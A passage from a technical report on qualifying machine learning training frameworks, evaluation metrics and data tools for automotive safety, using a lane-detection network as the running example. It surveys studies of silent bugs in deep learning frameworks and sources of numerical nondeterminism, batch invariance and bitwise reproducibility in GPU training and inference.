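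A written requirement for the rare class makes the defective network much less likely to pass. If the network may fail on at most 6% of road-works images, and the team must show this with 95% confidence, the defective network, with a failure rate of 7%, has less than a 5% chance of passing. The team would then be protected even if it never learned that its framework was faulty. It would need about 3,300 road-works images to give a sound network, with a failure rate of 5%, an 80% chance of passing. If the only requirement is an overall score, the defective network will almost certainly pass whenever a sound one would. The case for TCL1 is therefore much stronger for a team with requirements for each important class of input than for one with a single large test set.

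### Errors that training and testing share

The arithmetic so far assumes that the test does not share the framework's error. Machine learning teams are especially exposed to such common-cause errors because they often use the same code to prepare training and test data.

Suppose a faulty image-loading library swaps the red and blue channels of every image used to train and test a network. The network scores well in testing, but in the car, the camera software delivers the colors correctly. White lane markings look the same either way, so most drives go well. However, the network may miss the yellow markings at road works, because they were light blue in every training image. Adding test images would not reveal the fault, because the library would swap their colors too.

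This limits the share of errors that the test can detect. If 20% of framework errors also affect the test, and the test catches 95% of the others, it catches 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of all errors. Adding images cannot raise this above 80%. Guo's method of moving from TD3 to TD1 by using more images therefore fails for any function that training and testing share.

Which functions these are depends on the test setup:

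| Where the error is | Test inside the framework, with the same data code | Test on the car's computer, with independent data code |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient calculation | May lower the score | May lower the score |
| Convolution, when computing the network's outputs | Hidden, because training fitted the weights to the faulty arithmetic | Visible if the difference is large enough |
| Image loading | Hidden | Visible if the test images include the affected cases |
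| Labels | Hidden | Hidden until someone makes new labels |

The test never computes gradients, so gradient errors are not a common-cause problem, but they are hard to distinguish from ordinary poor training. The other errors would be easier to detect if the test does not repeat them.

Independent evaluation code can change a framework's rating. The team might use a different image decoder, have people who did not write the training pipeline write the code that reads labels and computes scores, and run the compiled network on the target device. It could then argue for TD1 or TD2, instead of TD3, for errors in image loading and output calculation. Validas recommends classifying a toolchain by feature and use, which suits this case because a single rating for all of PyTorch would have to be the worst that any of its safety-relevant functions received.

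Labels are harder to separate because annotated data are used both to train an algorithm and to evaluate it, as THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, notes in presenting its labelling tool. Suppose a label converter shifts every 20-pixel-wide lane marking five pixels to the right. A network that learned this shift perfectly would score 100% overlap with the shifted test labels, but 15/25, or 60%, with correct labels.

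A second set of labels reveals such a shift only if someone made it independently of the first. The exida engineers give an example in which a safety analysis finds that the second set is the first with a constant offset added. Their own lane-labeling example has a similar weakness. A pretrained LaneNet model proposes the labels, an annotator corrects them, and the team trains LaneNet on the result. If the annotator overlooks a faint marking that LaneNet missed, the label will contain the same mistake.

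Suppliers now offer fully automatic labelling for validation data, where this risk is greater. dSPACE, which sells test systems to carmakers, says its subsidiary understand.ai uses machine learning to produce the reference labels without manual work. The automotive supplier ZF has an annotation service that draws on reference sensors independent of the sensors under test, according to the trade magazine Autocar Pro. The reference data might therefore include a marking that the car's camera could not detect. The reference sensors must be accurate, and Tudoor's *Tool Management for Compliance* notes that measurement accuracy is critical to validation under ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

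### Validating an evaluation tool

If a framework is rated TCL1, the team relies on the evaluation tool, just as it relied on the comparison script when the exporter was rated TCL1. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat trust in tools and platforms as a separate part of the argument, needed before anyone can trust the performance evidence. Validas' TCL3 rating for evaluation tools follows from the same reasoning.

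A simulator's classification still depends on how engineers use it. Guo rates it TI1 if they use it for quick checks and do the actual verification on the hardware. If they do part of the final validation on it, the rating becomes TI2, and they can use an equivalence study to show that the simulator behaves enough like the hardware.

Qualifying a metric is much more manageable than qualifying a framework, because it has an exact definition. Validas uses accuracy as its example. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a lane marking, the tool counts true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), and computes

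accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Validas' method is to divide the possible inputs into groups that the tool should treat alike, and to test each group along with edge cases such as counts of zero. It applies equally to other metrics. Recall, for instance, is the share of real positives that the network finds, TP / (TP + FN). A small set of tests for both could look like this:

| Case | TP | TN | FP | FN | Accuracy | Recall |
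|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different counts | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Every answer right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every answer wrong | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No positives in the labels | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Undefined |
| No positive answers from the network | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The first row uses four different counts to make mix-ups detectable. A tool that confused false positives with false negatives would still report the correct accuracy of 0.7, but it would report a recall of 0.75 instead of 0.6. A correct result for one metric is therefore weak evidence that another is correct, even if both use the same counts.

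The tool's specification needs to state how the tool handles the undefined cases. Suppose a team requires an average recall of 0.90 over ten classes. The network scores 0.89 on nine of them, and the test set has no images of the tenth. If the tool skips the empty class, it reports 0.89 and the network fails. If it scores the empty class as 1, it reports 0.901 and the network passes because of the untested class. The tool should probably stop with an error message, since a missing class is a fault in the test set.

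Tests that start from the four counts also miss errors in the counting, such as the mismatched arrays described earlier, where a script compared every prediction with every label. To catch this, the tests have to start from arrays of predictions and labels in the shapes that the real pipeline produces. With predictions 1, 1, 0, 0 and identical labels, the correct accuracy is 1, but the faulty comparison gives 8 matches out of 16, or 0.5. With predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and the same labels, both methods give 0.5, and the test misses the fault. A training framework cannot be tested exhaustively, but four images give only 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256 combinations of predictions and labels, so a team can run all of them and compare the results with a short program that it has checked by hand.

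### Rating data tools by what they can damage

Data tools include annotation programs, format converters, and scripts that clean or combine datasets. To rate them, Validas starts with the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 requires of data, such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness. For each property, the team asks how the tool could damage it and which later step would detect the damage. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, extends a similar method, failure mode and effects analysis, to the whole machine learning pipeline.

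Applied to the lane network, the analysis might produce the following:

| Tool | Property at risk | Possible error | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation program | Accuracy | Saves curves at the wrong image scale | People view saved labels over the images in a different program |
| Automatic label proposer | Completeness | Omits faint markings | Annotators label a sample from scratch |
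| Duplicate remover | Representativeness | Deletes night images because dark images look alike | The team counts images by condition before and after |
| File converter or storage | Integrity | Cuts off or corrupts some label files | Checksums and file counts |
| Dataset version manager | Traceability | Supplies old labels after a correction | The training script records a fingerprint of the data it loaded |

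All of these tools are TI2. Without the check in the last column, a team has little basis for anything better than TD3, which gives the TCL3 that Validas recommends. With the check, the team can often argue for a better rating, because people can inspect labels by eye, for example to see whether a curve lies on a lane marking, but cannot inspect weights that way. If a converter misplaces 1% of the labels, a random sample of 300 images has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a badly misplaced curve is much easier to spot than a single wrong answer from a network. TCL3 is therefore a cautious initial rating for data tools, and a team can justify a lower TCL for some of them with fairly little effort.

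Sampling works less well for cleaning tools. A reviewer who looks at the remaining images sees correct labels but cannot notice that the tool deleted night images. Image counts before and after cleaning have to cover the right conditions, so someone must have recorded which images were taken at night. A tool that splits images into training and test sets can also put nearly identical frames from one drive into both. Every label would still be correct, but the test would partly measure how well the network memorized its training images. The list of properties should therefore also include independence between the two sets, which a script can check by looking for drives that appear in both.

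It is uncertain how often such errors go undetected. Mohamad and Knauss (2025), who conducted 19 interviews at six companies and four research institutes, note that there is little empirical understanding of how annotation errors arise and spread through the automotive supply chain. A supplier may have run the annotation program, in which case the company that trains the network cannot claim credit for the supplier's checks unless the supplier provides records of them.

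## Silent bugs in training frameworks

Renesas and Validas disagree about whether a team would notice an error in its training framework, and neither has measured how often such errors occur. Researchers have studied the question using bug reports. The popular frameworks are open source, so anyone can read which faults users reported and how developers fixed them.

### What the bug reports contain

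*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examines 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, TensorFlow's high-level programming interface. Three reviewers independently looked for reproducible faults that developers had confirmed and fixed, and that caused no crash, hang or error message. They found 77 silent bugs, sorted them into seven scenarios, and rated each bug's impact from level 1 to level 4. Level 1 bugs affect only the display, level 2 bugs misinform the user about the model, level 3 bugs change how the model operates with little effect on its output, and level 4 bugs change its results.

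| Scenario | Bugs | Share | Example | Level of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 29.9% | The average loss gave a small last batch the same weight as a full one | 2 |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | 20.8% | The optimizer ignored a change of learning rate | 3 |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | 19.5% | A progress bar flooded the screen with equals signs | 1 |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | 13.0% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after reloading | 4 |
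| Wrong resulting shape | 6 | 7.8% | Keras reported the wrong output shape for a custom layer | 2 |
| Performance degradation | 4 | 5.2% | Repeated evaluation used more and more memory | 3 |
| Wrong structure | 3 | 3.9% | The network contained a duplicate layer | 2 |

Wrong calculations were the most common scenario, with 23 bugs, 13 of them at level 4, the most harmful level. Six of the ten save and reload bugs were also at level 4. In a survey of 103 TensorFlow users, 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs with visible symptoms. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 55% of respondents had encountered such a silent bug.

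Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, studied a broader sample of 1,000 bugs that developers had fixed between 2018 and 2021, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. About half (514) caused crashes and 188 caused build failures. Another 243 made the framework behave wrongly without crashing, and 154 of these showed up during training. PyTorch had the most, 79 out of 250.

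A later study, *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 308 fixed bugs in frameworks that split the training of large language models across many GPUs. Of these, 168 came from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and 9 from Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were again crashes, incorrect results and build failures. The main root causes were misused programming interfaces, configuration errors, incorrect implementations and missing checks of preconditions. Splitting the work added other causes, such as processes that interfere with each other's data and faulty communication between machines. Almost any root cause could produce any of the common symptoms, which makes it hard to infer the cause from the symptom.

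Some of the incorrect results came from ordinary mistakes. In Colossal-AI, a data loader kept supplying the same prompts while the program ran normally. A model can memorize repeated prompts, so its loss may fall even though it never sees the rest of the data. In 48% of all 308 cases, developers fixed the bug by changing no more than ten lines of code. A release with few changed lines is therefore not necessarily low-risk.

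Silent errors can also start outside the framework. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) traced 88 silent training errors to their origins and found 32% in the framework, 32% in the user's own code, 12% each in mathematical operators and hardware, and 8% in compilers. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) treats compilers separately. *torchtest2* examined 27 silent bugs from two collections, one assembled by Jiang's group, and found that a tool that tests only the model could not detect 21 of them. Those 21 were in places such as the training loop, the data pipeline and the distributed training code.

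Recent work looks for unknown bugs instead of counting known ones. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, started from 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports. For each bug, their tool looked for functions that do a similar job to the faulty one, and a language model wrote a test to check them for the same kind of mistake. The tool found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7, 23 of which were more than three years old. At Amazon, Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in three frameworks for training language models.

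### Three bugs step by step

One TensorFlow user stored the learning rate in a variable so that the program could change it during training. The user tested this on a model with a single weight *a*, starting at 1, and the loss *a*². After one step at a learning rate of 0.1, the weight was 0.90. The user then set the rate to 0, which should have frozen the weight, and ran ten more steps. The weight went to 0.80, then 0.70, and ended at 0.005 because the optimizer was still using the old rate.

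The bug was not visible in the loss, which should have stayed at 0.81 but fell to about 0.00003, so the faulty run looked better than a correct one. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training to let the weights settle, but with this bug the weights would have kept changing in large steps. The user found the bug by printing the weight in a problem where the right answer was obvious, which it is not in a real network.

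Another user trained a tiny Keras network to sort four points into two classes, reaching a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. When the user saved the network and immediately reloaded it, accuracy on the same four points fell to 50%, and Keras gave no warning. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that changed during loading, and rate the bug at level 4.

The printed output suggests a different explanation, because the loss was still 0 after loading. This loss, the average of −log *p* for the correct class, can be 0 only if the network is right about every point. Unless the loss was also wrong, the weights were intact and the accuracy calculation was wrong. The code may have compared both of the network's outputs with the label instead of first picking the more probable class. For a point in class 1, the outputs are 0 and 1, so one of them matches the label. For a point in class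 0, the outputs are 1 and 0, and again one matches. Half of all comparisons therefore match, giving an accuracy of exactly 50%.

If this is what happened, the model lost nothing, and the bug belongs at level 2. It could still lead a team to discard a good network, and a similar fault that raised the score could lead a team to accept a bad one. Comparing the network's raw outputs and score before saving and after loading would distinguish the two explanations.

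The third case is much larger. In 2022 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used DeepSpeed to train BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. The software split the big layers between GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small ones, called LayerNorms. The copies should always have been identical. Training also used gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient *g* whenever its length ‖*g*‖ exceeds a limit *c*:

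*g* ← *g* · min(1, *c* / ‖*g*‖)

Jiang and colleagues explain that DeepSpeed clipped the gradients of the copied layers only on the first GPU. Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the gradient's length is 4, and its component for one weight is 2. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, that weight moves by 0.005 on the first GPU and by 0.02 on the others, and the copies drift further apart with every clipped step.

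The loss and accuracy looked normal, presumably because the rest of the network adapted to the mismatched copies during training. The damage appears when someone merges the pieces into one file to use the model, because a single version of each layer then replaces all the copies. BLOOM's developers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating another error, and spent nine more days merging the weights and limiting the harm. When Jiang's group reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

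### Why ordinary checks miss them

The loss measures how well the network fits the training signal it receives, and a faulty signal can be just as easy to fit. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a checker for distributed training, notes that runs with silent bugs can have loss and gradient curves much like those of a correct run.

*ATTUNE* (2026), which describes a system that tunes language model training for speed, shows that some faults barely change the loss. Its experiments compared the first-step loss of runs with planted faults to that of a correct run. Shifting the labels by one token raised the loss by at least 190%. Multiplying the learning rate by ten changed it by 0.02%, because the program computes the first loss before it updates any weights. Shifting the loss mask by one token raised it by 2.0%, but fault-free runs also differed by up to 1.98%, and the system missed the error.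 A tolerance tight enough to catch this fault would have come very close to rejecting correct runs.

Testers often run the same function on a CPU and a GPU and compare the results. This can expose a fault in one implementation, but it misses errors in logic that both share. It would have missed 30 of the 31 bugs that Zhang and colleagues found.

Silent bugs are hard to test for because a test needs a correct answer to compare against. Zhang's group distinguishes nine kinds of silent bug, and only wrong gradients have a fully general test, which is to change an input slightly and measure how much the output changes. For most of the others, someone has to work out what each function should do, and the documentation often gives only a short overview. The group also asked a language model whether a test had exposed a real bug. Only 30.8% of the cases it flagged were real, barely more than the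 28.2% that flagging every case would have given. The group used small models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger ones would probably do better, but they would have to work from the same limited documentation.

PyTorch's developers test it extensively, but Chen and colleagues found that version 1.9's own tests executed 64% of the lines of code and only 24% of the branches, the alternative paths that the code can take. A bug on a path that no test executes can remain until a user encounters it. That user may well blame their own program, as Tambon's group points out, and never report the bug. One respondent to the group's survey said they might not have noticed a wrong parameter "if the model converges anyway".

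### What the counts cannot show

The 24.3% figure is a share of fixed bugs, not of training runs. Calculating how often training runs go wrong would require knowing how many runs people carried out and how many a bug affected, and bug trackers record neither.

The share of silent bugs also depends heavily on how researchers collect the bugs. Tambon's group found 77 silent bugs, 6.6% of the reports they inspected. In Chen's sample of 250 TensorFlow bugs, 43 (17.2%) gave wrong results without a crash. The figures are compatible because Tambon's group accepted only reproducible bugs from user reports and excluded any with an error message, whereas Chen's group worked from the developers' fixes and used a broader category for wrong behavior.

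Both samples leave out silent bugs that nobody has noticed, so they probably understate how common silent bugs are relative to crashes. The mix of scenarios among the 77 bugs may also be unrepresentative, because performance degradation accounts for only 4 of them but was the most commonly reported scenario in the survey (55% of respondents). The researchers sent the survey to 4,187 email addresses and posted it on Reddit but received only 103 answers, and people who had experienced silent bugs may have been more likely to reply.

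The counts also don't show which frameworks are more reliable. Chen's group set its sample at 250 bugs per framework. Yu and colleagues counted only reports that had both a "bug" label and a link to the fix, so the gap between Megatron-LM's 9 bugs and DeepSpeed's 168 may reflect differences in how the two projects keep records more than differences in their code.

There is even less evidence for a small vision network trained on one GPU, such as the lane network. The BLOOM bug could not occur there, because training would use only one copy of each layer. Some of the other bugs were in code that a vision network might use. Chen's sample includes a PyTorch convolution that padded images along the wrong dimensions. If it simply swapped height and width, it would not have affected a network that pads both equally. Zhang's group found a wrong gradient in hardswish, a function used in some compact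 vision networks. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports pooling and padding functions in PyTorch that could write outside their own memory and silently corrupt other data. But tools like these search for inputs that make a function fail, so their results prove that faults exist and leave open whether ordinary training would ever trigger them.

### Confidence from use

Under ISO 26262, a tool's track record counts only if someone systematically recorded its malfunctions. Machine learning frameworks have many users but lack such records. PyTorch is among the most widely used, yet 23 of the bugs that Zhang's group found had been in it for more than three years.

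A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a team can point to *N* independent training runs with no recorded malfunction. If users notice a fraction *d* of the malfunctions that occur, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate per run is no higher than about

3 / (*N* · *d*)

If users notice every malfunction and see none in 10,000 runs, the upper limit on the malfunction rate is 0.03%. If they notice only one in a hundred, the limit rises to 3%. For crashes, the share that users notice, *d*, is close to 1, so long use is decent evidence that a framework will not crash. For silent bugs nobody knows *d*, so the formula gives no useful limit. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful because a thousand runs that never call a faulty function provide no evidence about it.

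One argument for the method is that bugs which survive for years tend to be harmless, and the 31 bugs partly support this. Seven were misleading messages, and only five were wrong outputs or gradients. Two of those five involved functions that only report whether a feature is supported. More than half of the 31 appeared only when a program combined several functions. A team that trains one type of network with a small, fixed set of functions could go through the known bugs, show that most do not affect it, and test the functions it uses much more thoroughly than PyTorch as a whole.

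Such a team could also improve its own track record by checking each run for silent errors and planting known faults to see what fraction the checks catch. That fraction would estimate *d*, though only for faults similar to the planted ones. Without such an estimate, a framework's number of users is a weak argument for anything better than TD3.

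## Nondeterminism and bitwise reproducibility in training and inference

A team can look for a malfunction in a training framework by training the same network twice and comparing the weights. On many setups the weights will differ even if nothing is broken, because training deliberately uses random numbers and the hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. A difference is evidence of a faulty tool only if the team can rule out both causes.

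*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Run-to-run determinism means that the same program on the same machine and configuration gives the same bits every time. Bitwise reproducibility means that the same computation also gives the same bits on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" of most frameworks offers only run-to-run determinism. The group, at the company Gensyn, trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, to be bitwise reproducible so that outsiders can recompute and check any step of its training.

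### What a random seed fixes

A seed fixes the intended randomness: the starting weights, the order of the images and, in some networks, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen values at each training step. *Determinism and reproducibility*, AMD's guide to its training software, describes fixed seeds as adding little overhead and treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal.

Even intended randomness can change with the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers also depend on how the software divides the work among threads. OPEN-1B's software avoids this by computing the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*.

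The order of the data can depend on the number of GPUs, because ordinary data loaders assign and shuffle data separately for each GPU. A run that restarts on four GPUs instead of eight may therefore get different batches. OPEN-1B's software arranges all the text in a single sequence of windows before distributing it, so that with *R* GPUs, window *m* goes to GPU *m* mod *R*. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that also keeps batches identical when the number of GPUs changes, if the data recipe stays the same.

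### Why the order of additions matters

Once the seed and the data order are fixed, any remaining variation comes from the arithmetic. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, as in the earlier example of 16,777,216 + 1 + 1, so two machines that add in different orders can get different results even if both work correctly.

The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps only 8 significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits, although GPUs usually add in a wider format and round at the end. Wider formats also introduce rounding errors, but smaller ones. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) takes eight numbers whose exact sum is 0, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

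### Where the order and the rounding change

| Cause | How it changes the result | Can two runs on one unchanged machine differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Cores add to a shared total in the order they finish | Yes |
| Kernel selection by timing | The fastest kernel has its own order of additions | Yes, if a different kernel wins |
| Batch size | Kernels divide long sums differently for small and large batches | Only if the batch size changes |
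| Split of work across GPUs | Each GPU adds up its own part first | Only if the split or the communication method changes |
| Fused multiply-add | The chip rounds once instead of twice | No |
| Subnormal numbers | Some chips replace the numbers closest to zero with zero | No |
| Rounding in matrix units | Vendors round intermediate sums differently | No |

Atomic additions cause some of the nondeterminism on GPUs, though people often blame them for all of it. They let many cores add to one total without overwriting each other, but the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model normally uses no atomic additions when it computes its outputs. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits each time. In language models, atomic additions matter mainly in training, when the software computes gradients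 for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. A common version of the gradient code avoids atomic additions but does 40% more arithmetic.

Kernel selection is a less obvious source of nondeterminism. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an autotuner compiles many versions of a kernel, times them and keeps the fastest. The versions are mathematically equivalent but may produce different bits. If two versions are almost equally fast, a small disturbance during the timing can determine which one is kept. A driver update can also change the bits that an unchanged program produces, because the driver sometimes translates the code into machine instructions when the program loads.

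The last three causes in the table matter when the hardware or the compiled program changes. A fused multiply-add computes *a* × *b* + *c* in one instruction and rounds only at the end. With three significant digits, computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in separate steps rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 and gives 0, while the fused version gives 0.0001. Compilers choose between the two methods differently for different chips.

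Subnormal numbers are those below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in the 32-bit format. Apple GPUs turn them into zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. Donaghy and colleagues made the other chips do the same as Apple's to get identical results everywhere.

Even with a fixed order of operations, GPUs from different vendors can give different results because they round differently. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using the same data and starting weights. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, the losses were the same on one GPU as on four from the same vendor, but they differed between vendors from the first step.

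### Batch invariance

Language model services process several users' requests together in a batch. A fast kernel splits each long sum among several GPU cores when the batch is small, because some cores would otherwise be idle, but can assign each whole sum to one core when the batch is large. The order of additions therefore depends on how many other requests the service is handling. A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the rest of the batch.

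Thinking Machines Lab tested this by computing the first row of a large matrix product once by itself and once together with 2,047 other rows. One entry differed by 1,669, which is roughly a thousandth of the largest entry in the result, about 1.7 million. The input values make the effect unusually large because partial sums reach about a billion before they cancel.

In a more realistic test from the same post, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so this first difference led to others. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the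 same.

Attention needed the largest change. An ordinary kernel splits a long sum into as many pieces as it takes to keep the GPU busy, so it might split 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 at one moment and into fewer, longer pieces at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, it always splits 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

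Batch size also matters for the lane network, because a team might evaluate it on 64 images at a time while the car processes one at a time. The network handles each image separately, so small differences do not accumulate from one image to the next, and a difference in the last digit can usually flip only pixels whose two scores are nearly tied. Training is more sensitive to these differences because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. According to Yang and colleagues, two training runs that differ only in such small numerical differences can produce meaningfully different models, and the retrained model gets some examples wrong that the earlier model got right.

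### How much results change

The largest reported effects are in models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* varied the number and type of GPUs and the batch size for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, running in bfloat16 and always choosing the most probable token. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. A team comparing two versions of such a model on different machines could mistake this variation for an improvement or a regression.

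Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Rhyner and colleagues divided a model among four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in bfloat16. They also asked a model 32 general-knowledge questions, first one at a time on one GPU and then in batches of four on four GPUs. None of the answers stayed the same in ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 25 in bfloat16 with PyTorch's deterministic mode on. Both setups had given identical answers when rerun without changes, so a test that only repeats the same run would have missed these differences.

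In the comparison of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, the median difference in loss was 0.75% on educational web text and 1.19% on computer code, with peaks of 13% and 20%. The runs lasted 200 steps, and each step used a single text of 4,096 tokens, so the loss would have been noisy anyway. The differences do not indicate that either vendor's model was worse. Given these results, an engineer who sees a 1% difference in loss between two machines cannot conclude that one of them is faulty.

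### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. A sampling engine, such as the inference library vLLM, runs the model to generate answers, and a program scores them. A training engine then adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. In its simplest, "on-policy" form, the method assumes that the model being trained is exactly the one that generated the answers.

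In practice, the two engines hold the same weights but use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A standard correction, called importance weighting, multiplies a token's contribution to training by

*w* = *p*(trainer) / *p*(sampler)

A small, consistent difference between two kernels is much more dangerous than random noise because it compounds across tokens. If the trainer gave every token of a 4,000-token answer a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler did, the ratio for the whole answer would be 1.001⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 55. Rounding errors of the same size in random directions would largely cancel, typically moving the ratio by only about 6%.

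Thinking Machines Lab compared three runs that trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. In one run, the sampler and the trainer differed numerically with no correction, and the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly in a second run, which used a correction to limit the effect of the numerical difference, and in a third, where engineers made the sampler and the trainer produce identical bits instead. vLLM (2025) reports lower rewards for a smaller model when the sampler used different kernels from the trainer. Three runs cannot establish how often training collapses, but they indicate that either the correction or identical bits can prevent it.

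### Fixing the order, and the price

The remedy with the least overhead is a deterministic mode. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's version replaces nondeterministic operators with deterministic ones and stops with an error if it has no replacement. This suits safety work because the user learns at once that the guarantee does not hold. The guarantee covers only one release on one platform. For Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large language models, Rhyner and colleagues cite a 2% slowdown from deterministic mode that NVIDIA's engineers reported in October 2026. In this mode, a run with the same configuration repeats exactly, but a run with a different number of GPUs may not match it.

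Determinism can also slow down computation on CPUs. Intel's mathematical library, oneMKL, reproduces its results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads all stay the same. Intel warns that fixing the type of instructions can more than halve the speed.

These guarantees depend on settings that are easy to change by accident. To get repeatable reinforcement learning, vLLM's *Reproducibility* has users uninstall one attention library, choose another, turn on deterministic modes in both engines and set three environment variables. Reinstalling the removed library later might break the guarantee. ISO 26262 has the team record a tool's configuration before rating it, and that record should include all these settings.

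Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones, at least in their first versions. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds (2.1 times as long), and a version with better attention code took 42 seconds (1.6 times as long). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a lower overhead of 34% with the same kernels in SGLang, another inference library.

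DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-V4, a large language model released in 2026. According to Yang and colleagues, its training and inference software is deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end. The developers replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with their own and avoided splitting sums wherever they could. For gradients, each group of cores adds into its own memory, and the software then combines the partial sums in a fixed order. The developers also turned off the compiler's "fast math" option by default because it lets the compiler rearrange calculations. Their matrix multiplication reportedly runs at least as fast as the usual split version in most major cases. This result covers only one operation, though a very important one, and suggests that much of the slowdown in earlier systems came from unfinished engineering.

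Bitwise reproducibility across different hardware slows computation far more. OPEN-1B's software, RepOps, performs additions in the same order on every chip, never fuses multiplications with additions, and discards subnormal numbers. Donaghy and colleagues found that stock PyTorch ran the same model 6.8 times as fast as RepOps on eight GPUs and 5.2 times as fast on 48. The gap narrowed because PyTorch lost a larger share of its speed to the slow network between machines, not because the reproducible arithmetic became faster.

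The comparison favors RepOps because it did most of its matrix work in 8-bit arithmetic, while PyTorch used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on eight GPUs. The real training run also computed a fingerprint of its state at every step, which slowed it further. At the speed measured with fingerprints, training OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens takes about 27 days on 48 GPUs, while stock PyTorch would have needed about four days.

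### CertiSum's exact sums

If a computer adds numbers without rounding, their order doesn't affect the sum. CertiSum, a system Rhyner and colleagues published in November 2026, relies on the fact that 4-bit numbers are so coarse that ordinary 32-bit addition can often add them without rounding.

In the MXFP4 format, each value is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Every block of 32 values shares a scale, which is a power of two. All the values in a row are therefore whole multiples of one small unit, half the smallest scale in the row. Write the two rows to be multiplied as whole numbers *a* and *b* in these units. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits and can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The sum is exact in any order if

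Σ |*aₖbₖ*| < 2²⁴

and the units themselves are neither too large nor too small for the format.

For example, the rows (6, 0.5, −6) and (4, 0.5, 4), with each value in a different block and all scales equal to 1, become (12, 1, −12) and (8, 1, 8) in units of one half. If the first and third blocks of both rows have a scale of 512 instead, the products from those blocks grow by a factor of 512², or 262,144.

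| Scale of blocks 1 and 3 | Products | Sum of absolute values | Adding in the order 1, 2, 3 | Adding in the order 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96, 1, −96 | 193 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 25,165,824, 1, −25,165,824 | 50,331,649 | 0 | 1 |

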